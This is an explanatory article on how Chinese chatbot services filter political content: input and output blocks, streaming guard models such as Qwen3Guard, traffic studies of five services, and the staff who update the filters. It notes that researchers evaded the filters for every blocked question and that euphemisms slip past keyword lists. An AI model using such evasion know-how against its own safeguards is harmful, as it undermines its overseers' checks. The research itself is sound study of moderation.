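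Experts who spoke to TechCrunch linked the dataset to the state. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of the study by Ablove and colleagues, called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. Michael Caster of the rights organisation Article 19 noted that the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees "public opinion work", the dataset's stated purpose. But public opinion monitoring is also a commercial industry in China. Its clients include companies protecting their brands, although local governments made up 57 percent of clients in 2013.

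The categories sort articles by subject, and a high priority doesn't necessarily mean deletion. The military material included a favourable bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers, which a censor would have no reason to remove. The known examples are articles and online posts rather than questions to a chatbot, and TechCrunch mentions chatbot censorship only as a possible further use. The dataset is good evidence that someone in China was using a language model to sort political content in late 2024, but it doesn't show that any chatbot screened its users' questions this way.

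## Screening the answer and deleting it

A service that checks only the question cannot be sure what the model will write in reply. Ablove and colleagues asked the five chatbots about the sources of tension between the United States and China. The question contains nothing forbidden, but a good answer is likely to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and Baidu's chatbot repeatedly blocked its own answers. A model's answers also vary, so the same question can produce a permitted answer one time and a forbidden one the next, and only a filter that checks the answers can distinguish them.

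Checking the question is still useful because it stops a conversation before the provider spends computing power on an answer. This check can be more lenient if the provider also has a reliable check on its answers. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of models that Alibaba's Qwen team built to judge whether text is safe. The team found that public test sets differ more in which questions they label harmful than in which answers they do. They suspect that some test designers let borderline questions through because they expect the chatbot to answer safely, while others prefer to stop risky questions before the chatbot answers.

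### Holding text back or removing it later

A provider that streams answers must either make users wait or show them text that it may have to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 50 tokens a second and a filter takes 0.3 seconds to check each batch of 50. The first batch is complete after one second, and the filter's result arrives at 1.3 seconds. If the service shows the text as the model writes it, about 65 tokens (50 × 1.3) are on the screen before a block can take effect. If the service holds each batch until the filter has cleared it, the user waits about 1.3 seconds for the first words.

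The delay does not grow as the answer gets longer. While the service displays one batch, the model writes the next, so the text keeps appearing at the normal speed, 1.3 seconds behind the model. This works only if checking a batch takes less time than writing it. If each check took 1.5 seconds and the filter could handle only one at a time, the display would fall another half second behind with every batch.

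Smaller batches reduce the wait and the amount of text users see before it is checked. With a check after every 10 tokens, the first result would arrive after 0.5 seconds, when about 25 tokens had appeared. But the model would finish a batch every 0.2 seconds, faster than the filter could check each one. The provider would have to run at least two checks at once and pay for five times as many.

Users can still see part of a forbidden statement when the service holds batches back. A sentence can begin harmlessly in one batch and become forbidden in the next, after the user has read the beginning. To prevent this, the service would have to hold back the whole answer, which would mean a wait of 10.3 seconds for 500 tokens.

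Few people can read 65 tokens in 1.3 seconds, but a screen recording would preserve them. Services can also expose much more text than in this example, since DeepSeek and Qwen had on average sent most of an answer before blocking it.

### Guard models

A keyword filter can search an unfinished answer as easily as a finished one, but a classification model has more difficulty because half a sentence can still end in many ways. Developers have therefore built guard models, which are classification models designed to judge users' questions and chatbots' answers. Some can judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights.

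The generative version is a language model that judges a whole text. It receives the conversation, a written safety policy and a list of categories. It outputs a verdict (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category and, if it is judging an answer, whether the chatbot refused. Using this version on a streamed answer takes a lot of computation, because it must reprocess all the text so far at each check. Checking a 512-token answer every 32 tokens would mean processing 4,352 tokens in total (32 + 64 + … + 512).

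The streaming version reads each token only once. At every token, a Qwen3 model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. A small added component, called a classification head, multiplies an adjusted version of this list by learned weights and applies the softmax function to produce two sets of probabilities, one for the three severity levels and another for the categories. A separate head classifies the user's question. The guard outputs only these classifications, and the software around it determines whether to interrupt the conversation.

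To train the streaming version, Zhao and colleagues needed to know the point at which each harmful answer became harmful, but their labels applied to whole answers. They located the point in two steps:

1. They cut an answer off after a given token and had several language models complete it many times. The token became a candidate if the generative guard judged at least 85 percent of the completed answers unsafe or controversial.
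2. They asked a larger language model to judge the cut-off text as it stood, without predicting what would follow. If it also found the text unsafe, they treated the token as a possible starting point.

The first token to pass both steps became the boundary, and every token from there on received the harmful label. The second step matters because an opening such as "Here is how to pick a lock:" contains no instructions itself but can lead to them in almost every completion.

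Token-level labels take a lot of computing to produce. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs no such labels and no training of its own. It compares this guard with three other streaming systems, Qwen3Guard, SCM and Kelp, and counts an answer as unsafe if a guard raises an alarm at any point.

Under that rule, a long answer gives a guard many chances to make an error. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 5 percent of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by acting only when it flags two tokens in a row. This probably helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a phrase that causes a false flag at one token is likely to cause another at the next.

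A guard is somewhat less accurate when it judges unfinished text. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). On a scale where 100 means no mistakes, the streaming version scored about two points lower on average than the generative one.

The team also measured how quickly the streaming version reacts. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and in 86 percent of them the guard raised its first alarm within that sentence. In the rest, it raised the alarm too early, too late or not at all. The figure may be lower for ordinary traffic, because the team had discarded answers on which the annotators disagreed.

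The guard was slower on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, the working notes that some models write before they answer. It detected the harmful content within 128 tokens in about 67 percent of these cases, which is about 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. Displaying reasoning therefore gives users more text to read and makes harmful content harder to filter.

Training can also build a guard's judgments into the weights of the model it judges. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only answers that the generative guard rated safe. On a test of mostly harmful requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. When they also rewarded helpful answers and penalised refusals, the rate fell to 5.3 percent, while an independent guard still rated 98.1 percent of the answers safe.

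### How Qwen3Guard treats politics

Qwen3Guard's published definition of its "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers only false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that is deliberately created or spread and that could deceive the public or cause social harm. By that definition, the guard should let an accurate account of the 1989 massacre through.

It is hard to tell whether the guard follows this definition. Zhao and colleagues tested it on their own set of political material, which includes 4,038 answers, half of them labelled harmful, but they do not explain how they decided which political claims were false. For the training data, they had several Qwen models propose labels and combined these by vote, using a small set of human labels as a reference. A Qwen model that has learned an official version of history could label a true statement as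 false, and the guard would then learn the same mistake. The report gives no evidence that this happened.

The scores on the political answers also depend on whether a provider treats text that the guard labels "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

| Size (billion weights) | Whole answer, strict | Whole answer, loose | Token by token, strict | Token by token, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
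| 0.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 90.4 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 70.5 |

In strict mode, the two larger streaming guards do about as well as the generative ones. In loose mode, every streaming guard scores at least 14 points lower than its generative counterpart. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average loss of two points using the better mode for each test set, so it doesn't reflect this gap. The streaming guards probably score lower in loose mode because they label many harmful political answers controversial instead of unsafe. A provider that wanted to catch political content during streaming would need strict mode, which would also block disputed material in other categories unless the provider set a separate rule for politics.

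The team trained stricter and more tolerant versions of the guard on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label "controversial" to texts that the versions classified differently. The label therefore marks borderline cases for a classifier, not necessarily subjects that people argue about.

Guard models from elsewhere did badly on the same political answers. LlamaGuard4, from the American company Meta, scored 22.9, and the best of the earlier models scored 46.5. These models follow other safety policies, so they may have missed political falsehoods because nobody trained them to look for any, or passed answers that only a Chinese censor would object to, or both.

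The Qwen team warns that the guard may not account for regional laws and cannot adapt its policy to the user's location. The guard's scores also do not measure the filter on Alibaba's own chatbot, which may work differently.

### What the user sees

When a filter flags an answer, the service can cut it short. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu's chatbot sometimes displayed only a word or two of an answer that had reached the browser in full. The chatbot kept cutting off its answers to the same questions, so they ruled out a slow connection as the cause.

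DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen replaced answers with an error message, sometimes after showing them briefly. Qwen's message began with "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" before warning about inappropriate content, so a user who read only the first sentence could mistake the block for a connection problem.

A service can also end the answer with a refusal in the chatbot's voice, as Doubao does. Doubao also shows a pop-up notice, but once that has gone, the conversation looks to anyone who returns to it as if the model itself started to answer and then refused.

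Finally, the service can leave the answer in place and add a warning. Baidu's chatbot sometimes showed a complete answer with a suggestion to change the subject. Qwen sometimes showed a brief notice about sensitive content but left the text unchanged and let the conversation continue. In Qwen's network traffic, the notice coincided with an error in a request that normally returns suggested follow-up questions. The filter may therefore have blocked only those suggestions, without flagging the answer.

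### Two disappearances in November 2026

A more recent test, AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, in Spanish and Chinese on the night of 17 November 2026. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished, and the test recorded what one of these deletions removed.

In one of the two cases, the lab asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Spanish whether Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and similar sites delete feminist posts or accounts. The chatbot displayed its reasoning as it worked, and the lab saved a copy a few seconds after sending the question. By then the model had described the question as sensitive and called for "factual and balanced information". It had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including an academic article and two Chinese reports about accounts closed for "inciting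 gender antagonism". It had begun to summarise them, noting that the Cyberspace Administration of China targets the "promotion of extreme feminism" in its campaigns to clean up the internet.

When AIthropology Lab looked again, the service had replaced all of this with "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." According to the lab, the deleted description of government policy was accurate. The regulator had announced such a campaign on 19 January 2025 and named extreme feminism among its targets.

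The text's disappearance suggests an external block. The text was reasoning rather than a finished answer, but the user could read it, so the case counts as response deletion. The trigger is less certain. The filter may have reacted to the reasoning, or to the start of an answer that appeared between the lab's two looks at the screen.

Two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. If the lab asked every model each question once in each language, it held 108 conversations, and text disappeared in about 2 percent of them. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 6.5 percent. The sample was not random, because the lab tested one politically sensitive subject on a single night. It may also have missed deletions that happened before anyone saved the screen.

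The DeepSeek case shows that the service was still removing visible text in late 2026, as it was when Fortune tested it in 2025. The lab's question was in Spanish, while Ablove and colleagues had tested only English and Chinese. DeepSeek's filtering therefore covers Spanish too, although one case is not enough to tell whether it is equally strict in that language.

### What a block reveals about censorship

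Deletion gives users the clearest evidence of censorship and, if they read quickly, a rough idea of what the service removed. If DeepSeek had used the slower design of filtering its text before displaying it, AIthropology Lab would have seen only the apology and could not have told it apart from a trained refusal.

When a refusal comes in the chatbot's voice, users may conclude that the model knows nothing about the subject or that its makers consider the question dangerous. Pan and Xu, who compared Chinese and American models, warn that apologies and neutral explanations make censorship harder to notice and can quietly shape what people think and do, the Croatian news site tportal reported in *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*. In one example, a chatbot did not refuse a question about internet censorship in China, but it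 left out the Great Firewall and answered that the authorities manage the internet in accordance with the law.

Users can easily mistake an answer that stops after two words for a technical fault, and those who blame the connection will probably try again. When a warning appears beside a complete answer, users can see that the provider considers the subject sensitive. The warning may still discourage them from asking more, particularly if they know that the provider keeps a record of their conversations.

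Even an explicit warning doesn't give the reason for the block. Commercial filters such as Alibaba's screen for pornography and violence as well as politics, and "inappropriate content" could refer to any of these. A user who asked about a political event can guess the reason, but someone whose harmless question led the model to mention a forbidden name may have no idea why the answer was blocked.

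Guard models also make it possible to censor an answer without showing the user a block. Zhao and colleagues connected their streaming guard to a method called CARE, which keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the guard flags text, the system discards it, prompts the model to reconsider and has it rewrite the passage, up to five times. With Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of answers that another model judged safe from 47.5 to 85.7 percent. The average delay was 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The experiment dealt with safety in general, and it is not known whether any Chinese chatbot uses the method for political content. If one did, its users would notice only a short pause before reading a complete answer.

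## Where five services blocked: the traffic study of 2025

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues recorded what the servers of five Chinese chatbot services sent to a browser and compared it with what appeared on the screen, to find out at which stage the services blocked content. When a service blocked a question at the input, it almost always blocked it again on the next attempt. The services blocked answers far less consistently, and often did so after most of the text had reached the user's computer.

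### How the study worked

Three experts on Chinese information controls helped the team compile 80 questions on sensitive subjects. The team wanted some questions that the services would block and some that they would answer. It wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, making 240 versions. Between 9 and 16 March, it submitted every version to each service five times, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service and 6,000 overall. The models were Baidu's chatbot in its Lightning Mode, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao, Kimi-1.0 and Qwen-2.5 Max, all with web search switched on.

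A program imitated a human user. It opened a service's website, started a new chat, typed the question one character at a time with short pauses, and saved the text that appeared on the page. Starting a new chat each time prevented one sensitive question from affecting the response to the next. If a service reported too many requests, the program tried the question again later.

Meanwhile, the team used its control of the browser to intercept and decrypt the traffic between it and the server. The traffic contained text that the page had hidden, or had removed before the program could save it.

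DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen label their blocks with error codes, so they were easy to count. Baidu's chatbot and Doubao don't, so the team had to identify blocks by combining several signs, such as a stock apology and a pop-up notice suggesting another subject. The counts for these two services depend more on the team's judgment.

The traffic also contained labels that users never see. Baidu's server sent a field called "isSafe", usually set to 0 or 1, and a value of 2 coincided with the notice suggesting a change of subject. Doubao's server attached a number from 0 to 13 to each conversation in a field about risk processing, and every block carried one of four numbers (1, 5, 6 or 13). The traffic doesn't show what the numbers mean, but their range suggests that ByteDance sorts conversations into more categories than safe and unsafe. Qwen tagged unblocked questions by subject. "Politics" and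 "Censorship" were among the most common tags, and "Core Socialist Values" also appeared.

### One question on Qwen

For example, when asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent a complete answer that named Xi Jinping and attributed his influence to his position in the Communist Party. An output block then replaced the answer on the page with a notice that mentioned a connection problem.

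The traffic shows that the question passed the input filter, the model answered it in full, and an output filter then blocked the answer. The answer contained no criticism of Xi, so the output filter probably reacted to his name or to the subject. A researcher who saw only the page might have concluded that the model had refused or that the connection had failed.

Other services stopped the same question at different points. Kimi blocked the version in simplified characters at the input. DeepSeek accepted the question and then blocked its own answer in at least four of the five attempts in each language.

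### How much each service blocked

The table shows how many question versions each service blocked at least once, how many attempts it blocked, and at what stage the blocks occurred. Some counts come directly from the paper, and others are calculated from its percentages. The split of DeepSeek's earlier blocks between input and search is an estimate.

| Service | Versions blocked at least once (of 240) | Attempts blocked (of 1,200) | Input | Search phase | Output |
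|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | 504 | 1 | 107 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 384 | 60 | 121 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 230 | about 80 | about 7 | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | about 223 | 165 | 0 | about 58 |
| Doubao | 14 | about 62 | about 55 | 0 | about 7 |

Baidu's chatbot blocked 78 percent of the versions at least once, but only 42 percent of the attempts, because it often blocked a question one day and answered it another. DeepSeek blocked many more versions at least once than Qwen did, but the two services blocked almost the same number of attempts, so someone who asked one of these questions once was about as likely to be blocked by either.

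Qwen and Doubao mostly blocked the user's question, while Baidu's chatbot and DeepSeek mostly blocked the model's answer. Kimi blocked at all three stages, with nearly a third of its blocks coming after a search. Across the five services, almost three fifths of all blocks were on the output.

The team counted external blocks, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean it was the least censored service. A service needs fewer of these blocks if its model has learned to avoid forbidden statements. Doubao's model refused some questions itself, and the study did not systematically look for slanted answers.

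The published paper misplaces one of these counts. It gives 143 as the number of DeepSeek's input blocks, but it also reports that output blocks made up 62.2 percent of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, which is 143. The table therefore lists 143 under output. The team has published its raw data, so others can check the counts.

### Consistent input blocks, erratic output blocks

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a version of a question at the input, it did so in all five attempts. The counts in the table give about 72 such combinations of version and service, or 360 attempts. If the filters had missed such questions at random even 2 percent of the time, the chance of blocking every attempt would have been less than one in a thousand (0.98³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0007).

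The consistency suggests that nothing random affects the decision. It doesn't show whether the services use keyword lists or classification models, because a classifier can also give the same text the same score every time.

Baidu's chatbot made only one input block, but it stopped 38 times, for ten versions, after announcing its search queries and before sending any results. Because Baidu's search queries repeat the user's own words, a filter at this point examines much the same text as an input filter. Ablove and colleagues therefore consider the two kinds of block similar in function, although Baidu's were somewhat less regular.

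Output blocks were much harder to predict. The team found 349 combinations of version and service with at least one output block, but only 29 were blocked in all five attempts. The paper's figures for each service (13 for Baidu, nine for DeepSeek, eight for Kimi and two for Qwen) add up to 32, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. With either total, fewer than one in ten of these combinations produced a block every time. On average, they produced about 2.3 blocks in five attempts.

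These figures also show an error in the paper's count for Baidu. The paper attributes all 396 output blocks to 82 versions, but if 13 of those were blocked five times and the other 69 at most four times, they could account for no more than 341 blocks. Subtracting the other services' combinations from 349 leaves about 165 for Baidu, which would be consistent with 396 blocks.

The output filter may be consistent even if the blocking varies, because the model's answers differ between attempts. The most consistently blocked questions support this explanation. DeepSeek could hardly answer the question about China's leader without naming Xi Jinping. Baidu's chatbot was similarly likely to mention the South China Sea when asked about tension between China and the United States, and the service blocked its answer in at least four of five attempts in each language. The published traffic would allow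 a stronger test, because it contains blocked and unblocked answers to the same questions.

Output filters also affected a much wider range of questions than input filters did. Of the 240 question versions, 197 triggered an output block on at least one service, while 41 triggered an input block. A provider that relied only on its input filter would have let most of the objectionable answers through.

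### Overlap between the filters

Ablove and colleagues found that they could evade the filters for every blocked question. They also found signs that the input and output filters screen for some of the same things. Thirty-six percent of the questions they used to probe the output filters involved at least one term that also triggered an input filter.

This overlap could arise because a provider uses one keyword library for both filters, or because the compilers of two separate libraries worked from the same official priorities. The services also don't all check for a given subject at the same stage. Six of the 30 questions that most often led to output blocks triggered an input block on another service.

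### Differences by language

Every service blocked fewer questions in English than in either form of Chinese, but most of the gaps were small.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Despite the similar totals, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked largely different questions at the input in English than in Chinese. Each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional characters. Converting both scripts to one form would explain this match. English needs separate entries, and these apparently don't match the Chinese ones closely.

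Two questions triggered an input block on four services in both Chinese scripts. One was about Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the other was about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre.

Qwen blocked English input more often than any other service did. It blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, although it usually answered both in full in Chinese. A Chinese service is therefore not always more permissive in English. Alibaba may have compiled its English list with foreign users in mind, but the traffic is not enough to confirm this.

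### Searches and blocks

Each service determines whether a question needs a web search. Among attempts that passed the input filter, Qwen completed a search 98 percent of the time, Baidu's chatbot 89 percent, Kimi 81 percent, Doubao 60 percent and DeepSeek 15 percent.

Kimi answered 67 percent of questions after a search and 91 percent without one. DeepSeek answered 22 percent after a search and, according to the paper, 88 percent without one. But the 88 percent figure would imply more output blocks than DeepSeek's total of 143, so the size of its gap is uncertain.

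Search results could cause more blocks by bringing forbidden material into the answer. The services might also search more often when a question is about current politics, in which case the subject would explain both the search and the block. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search on and off.

Baidu's chatbot showed the opposite pattern. It answered 65 percent of questions after a completed search but only 2 percent after announcing search queries and abandoning the search. The abandoned search may have been a sign that Baidu had already flagged the question.

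The sources in the search results do not explain why the services blocked at different rates. When the results included Wikipedia, which the Great Firewall blocks, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 attempts, Kimi 107 of 264 and Qwen 34 of 373. But Qwen had already stopped many sensitive questions at the input, so those that reached its search engine may have been milder.

### What reached the user's computer

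All five services sent part or all of an answer before blocking it. To compare lengths fairly across languages, the team counted every answer's tokens with the same tokenizer. The blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as their ordinary ones, while Kimi usually stopped sooner. Doubao had too few output blocks for a useful comparison.

Ablove and colleagues presented an example of Baidu's hidden answers at a conference in 2026. The page displayed one sentence about how Mao's Cultural Revolution had changed Chinese society, but the traffic contained an answer of about 250 words. Much of the hidden text was favourable, crediting Mao with leading the country towards a modern, industrialised society, but it also called him an "absolute ruler". The filter may have reacted to that passage or to the subject as a whole.

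When a service blocked an answer after completing a search, it had also already sent every link it found to the user's computer. Baidu's chatbot returned an average of 24 links per question and DeepSeek 18, compared with about six for Doubao and five for Qwen. In another example from the presentation, about mass surveillance in China, the browser received links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*, then several sentences that mentioned arbitrary detention in Xinjiang. The user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

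Few users inspect their network traffic, so the leaks hardly weaken the censorship. They are more useful to researchers, who can see from them that a model has answered and where the service intervened. Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last.

The traffic also showed that DeepSeek and Kimi sent usage data to a monitoring service run by a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the competing chatbot Doubao. Every service except DeepSeek contacted servers in China, and Baidu's chatbot included the user's full question in requests related to its bot test. These connections matter for privacy, but nothing in the study suggests that the shared monitoring service decides what to block.

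### How far the results apply

The experts chose the questions to provoke censorship, so the block rates do not measure how often ordinary users are blocked. By contrast, when Spörer asked eight Chinese models about company reports, the final data included only 18 content-filter refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent, although these requests went through APIs rather than chat pages. The 240 versions of the experts' questions cover only 80 subjects, so agreement between two translations of a question is not independent evidence.

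The team asked each question in a new chat, so the results don't show whether the services become stricter as a conversation develops, or whether they detect a forbidden subject that emerges over several messages. The team left search available throughout, and each service controlled when it ran. The results include many answers written without a search, but they don't show how often each service would block if the user switched search off.

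The team ran the main test from the United States. In February 2025 it had also tried the services on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where it found the same software and similarly consistent input blocks. It did not test from mainland China, where a service could apply different rules. Researchers found in 2016 that WeChat did so. The results are therefore better evidence of what users abroad encounter than of what users in mainland China encounter, and they show that Chinese political censorship reaches users abroad.

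The study covered websites, not phone apps. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese AI search services drew on systematically different sources in their app and web versions. Different sources could produce different answers, so the two versions could block different outputs even if their filters were identical.

The services changed during the study. Alibaba had first offered Qwen only through a console for business customers, then opened it to the public. Baidu's chatbot began to offer DeepSeek's models, and Kimi started to accept Google accounts. The companies have since released several new generations of models, so the rankings from March 2025 are a poor guide to which service blocks most today.

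### Later measurements

In August 2025, China Media Project found similar behaviour when it tested several chatbots on the companies' own websites. It asked about police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan where officers had beaten protesters that month. Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM refused immediately. DeepSeek began an answer about the protests and then removed it. Baidu's Ernie instantly displayed what looked like a prepared statement calling the claim of police beatings inaccurate. When asked about the bullying case behind the protests, Doubao provided information but suggested changing the subject. The test was too small to yield rates, but DeepSeek was still deleting answers and Doubao was still comparatively open.

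Larger tests since then have mostly used APIs, which are easier to query automatically. *AI Watchman*, the monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), tracks DeepSeek over time through its API, because informal checks suggested that the API reproduced what website users saw. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the accuracy and consistency of answers from APIs and chatbot interfaces. API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and changing the available API settings did not reliably close the gap. This is a reason for caution when comparing API results with the 2025 study, although the comparison was not about censorship.

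Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured external blocks on Kimi K3 in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked the model in four different ways to write a social media post about each of 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Moonshot AI's filter rejected 55 of the 200 requests with an error. Kimi produced a post that preserved or strengthened the claim in only 24 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for uncontroversial political claims.

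If all 200 requests entered that calculation, about 152 failed to produce such a post, and the filter's errors account for just over a third of those failures. In most of the others, Kimi returned text that declined the request or weakened the claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate fell further, from 96 to 18 percent, but Quelle and colleagues report no comparable errors from its provider. They acknowledge that they cannot generally separate the effects of training from those of filtering, so DeepSeek's result doesn't establish that the company has moved its censorship from the filter into the weights.

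A game described in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) exposed filters by accident. Models received the opening paragraphs of up to 1,024 Wikipedia articles and had to identify one of the articles by asking yes-or-no questions. Zhipu's API rejected every request with 1,024 paragraphs. Moonshot's rejected most of them and also rejected requests with 512.

Further tests traced the rejections to three articles, about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s, and the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng. The article about Cheng triggered both companies' filters. They may have reacted to sexual rather than political content, since the paragraph mentions an accusation, which Cheng denies, that he solicited prostitutes.

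Moonshot's filter was also less predictable than Kimi's input filter had been in 2025. It blocked ten identical requests in a row, although two earlier requests with the same text had passed. One of eight games with 1,024 paragraphs also ran to the end. These requests were about 126,000 tokens long, while the 2025 questions were one sentence each, so the filter may have become less consistent or may handle long texts differently. Moonshot could also have changed its rules between requests, or run different versions of the filter on different servers, as Ruo and colleagues suspected Tencent's translation service of doing.

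## The people who watch, correct and update the filters

When a filter blocks a request it accepted a few minutes earlier, someone at the company may have just edited its rules. Chatbot providers rely on people for three kinds of work. Annotators label examples for training the model, so their judgments shape its weights. Monitoring staff watch the live service, handle complaints and look for answers the filters should have blocked. Policy staff turn official instructions and news events into keywords for the filters and test questions for the model.

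At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. The national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025, issued by SAMR and SAC in April 2025) makes monitoring staff responsible for following national policy and doesn't mention a separate policy team. Still, the jobs affect different layers. A new keyword can take effect within minutes, but a new label doesn't affect the model until the developer next trains it.

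### Annotators

An annotator might read two draft answers to a question about Tibet and mark the one that better follows the company's written rules. The developer then trains the chatbot's model to write more answers like it. The developer could also use the same label to train a classification model, which would change a filter instead of the chatbot's weights.

The standard is stricter about labels meant to make answers safer than about labels that teach a model ordinary tasks. Staff only have to check a sample of each batch of ordinary labels, but at least one reviewer must approve every safety label. Nobody may both label and review within the same task. Software may apply the labels, but assessors look for a record that a person reviewed each safety item. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, 50,000 items would take about 417 hours, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work for one person,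 which even a start-up could afford.

Annotators must complete training and pass an assessment that covers the law, the labelling rules and how to recognise risks. Assessors examine the training records and at least ten sets of task records. The records can show that a second person approved a label, but not whether that person read the answer carefully.

Engineers who spoke anonymously to the Chinese-language outlet Initium Media compared the work to a game of Whac-a-Mole. According to Ryan and colleagues, the people who train the models must keep anticipating euphemisms and allegories that could slip past keyword filters. They give the example of Baidu's Ernie Bot, which immediately ended a conversation when asked to draw a "yellow bear in a red shirt", an allusion to the banned comparison of Xi Jinping with Winnie-the-Pooh. They connect this case with training, but an abrupt end to a conversation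 is more typical of an external block, so someone may have caused it by updating a keyword list.

### Why people review a chat after the answer

Staff have no time to approve a chatbot's answer while the user waits for it, so they usually review chats afterward.

Staff also can't read everything. The search-engine censor whom Batke and Edelson cite says frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds per item over an eight-hour shift. A chatbot's answer may take a minute to read, so one person could read about 480 a day. A service that produced ten million answers a day would need more than 20,000 people to read them all. If its filters selected one percent of the answers for review, about 200 people would be enough.

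Late review also achieves less on a chatbot than on a social network. Deleting a post after ten minutes keeps it from everyone who would have seen it later, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, who has already seen it. The reviewer can still change how the service treats later questions.

The keyword list is the quickest part to change, and reviewers at Qihoo 360 help to update it. If they find a forbidden answer that every filter missed, they can add the terms that would have caught it.

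A reviewer's findings can also affect the user's account. The standard requires providers to announce when they will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, but lets each provider choose the number of violations. Social media companies also report some users to the authorities. A 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which Batke and Edelson cite, found that these companies choose whom to report based more on users' influence and reach than on the subject of their posts. A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so this finding is little help in predicting which chatbot users a provider would report.

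Changing the model takes the longest. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and also improve the model through further training. A bad answer that a reviewer finds can become an example for annotators, and the correction reaches users with the next version of the model.

### What the standard requires of monitoring staff

Clause 6.5 of the standard requires a provider to employ monitoring staff in numbers "appropriate to the scale of the service" and to use their findings to improve its output. Assessors check the staffing documents, look for records of improvements and interview the staff about their duties. Because the clause sets no ratio of staff to users, two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

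The standard lists the duties of following national policy and of collecting and analysing complaints from third parties. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include reading users' conversations, so a provider might meet the requirement with staff who study complaints and test the chatbot themselves.

Clause 6.4 requires providers to offer at least one way to complain, such as a telephone number, an email address or a chat window, and to set rules and a time limit for handling complaints. Each provider chooses its own time limit, and assessors check its records against that limit. A user could complain about a wrongful block as well as a harmful answer, but the clause does not require the provider to reverse its decision. On Chinese platforms in general, Ryan and colleagues found that users had no formal way to appeal against a removal or an account restriction.

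### Turning instructions into keywords and questions

Policy staff have to work out which words an official instruction covers, since the authorities don't supply a complete list, and notice when an ordinary word becomes sensitive. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi's reference to "immortality". The message stayed visible on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tested the phrase and confirmed the block. The phrase is ordinary, so WeChat probably added it to its filters after Xi's remark.

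For a chatbot, policy staff also need test questions to check whether the model brings up the new subject unprompted. The standard's reference methods call for keyword updates at least weekly and new test questions at least monthly. Officials have also run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and 01.AI submit their models for review, according to an excerpt in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* on the linguistics blog Language Log.

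In 2025 job advertisements, companies sought content review managers who could prepare for coded political speech, new memes and the spread of sensitive material after breaking news. These managers also design how reviewers report mistakes to engineers. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements and found that the most common salary range was 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month (about $1,400 to $2,800).

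### Evidence from social media and search

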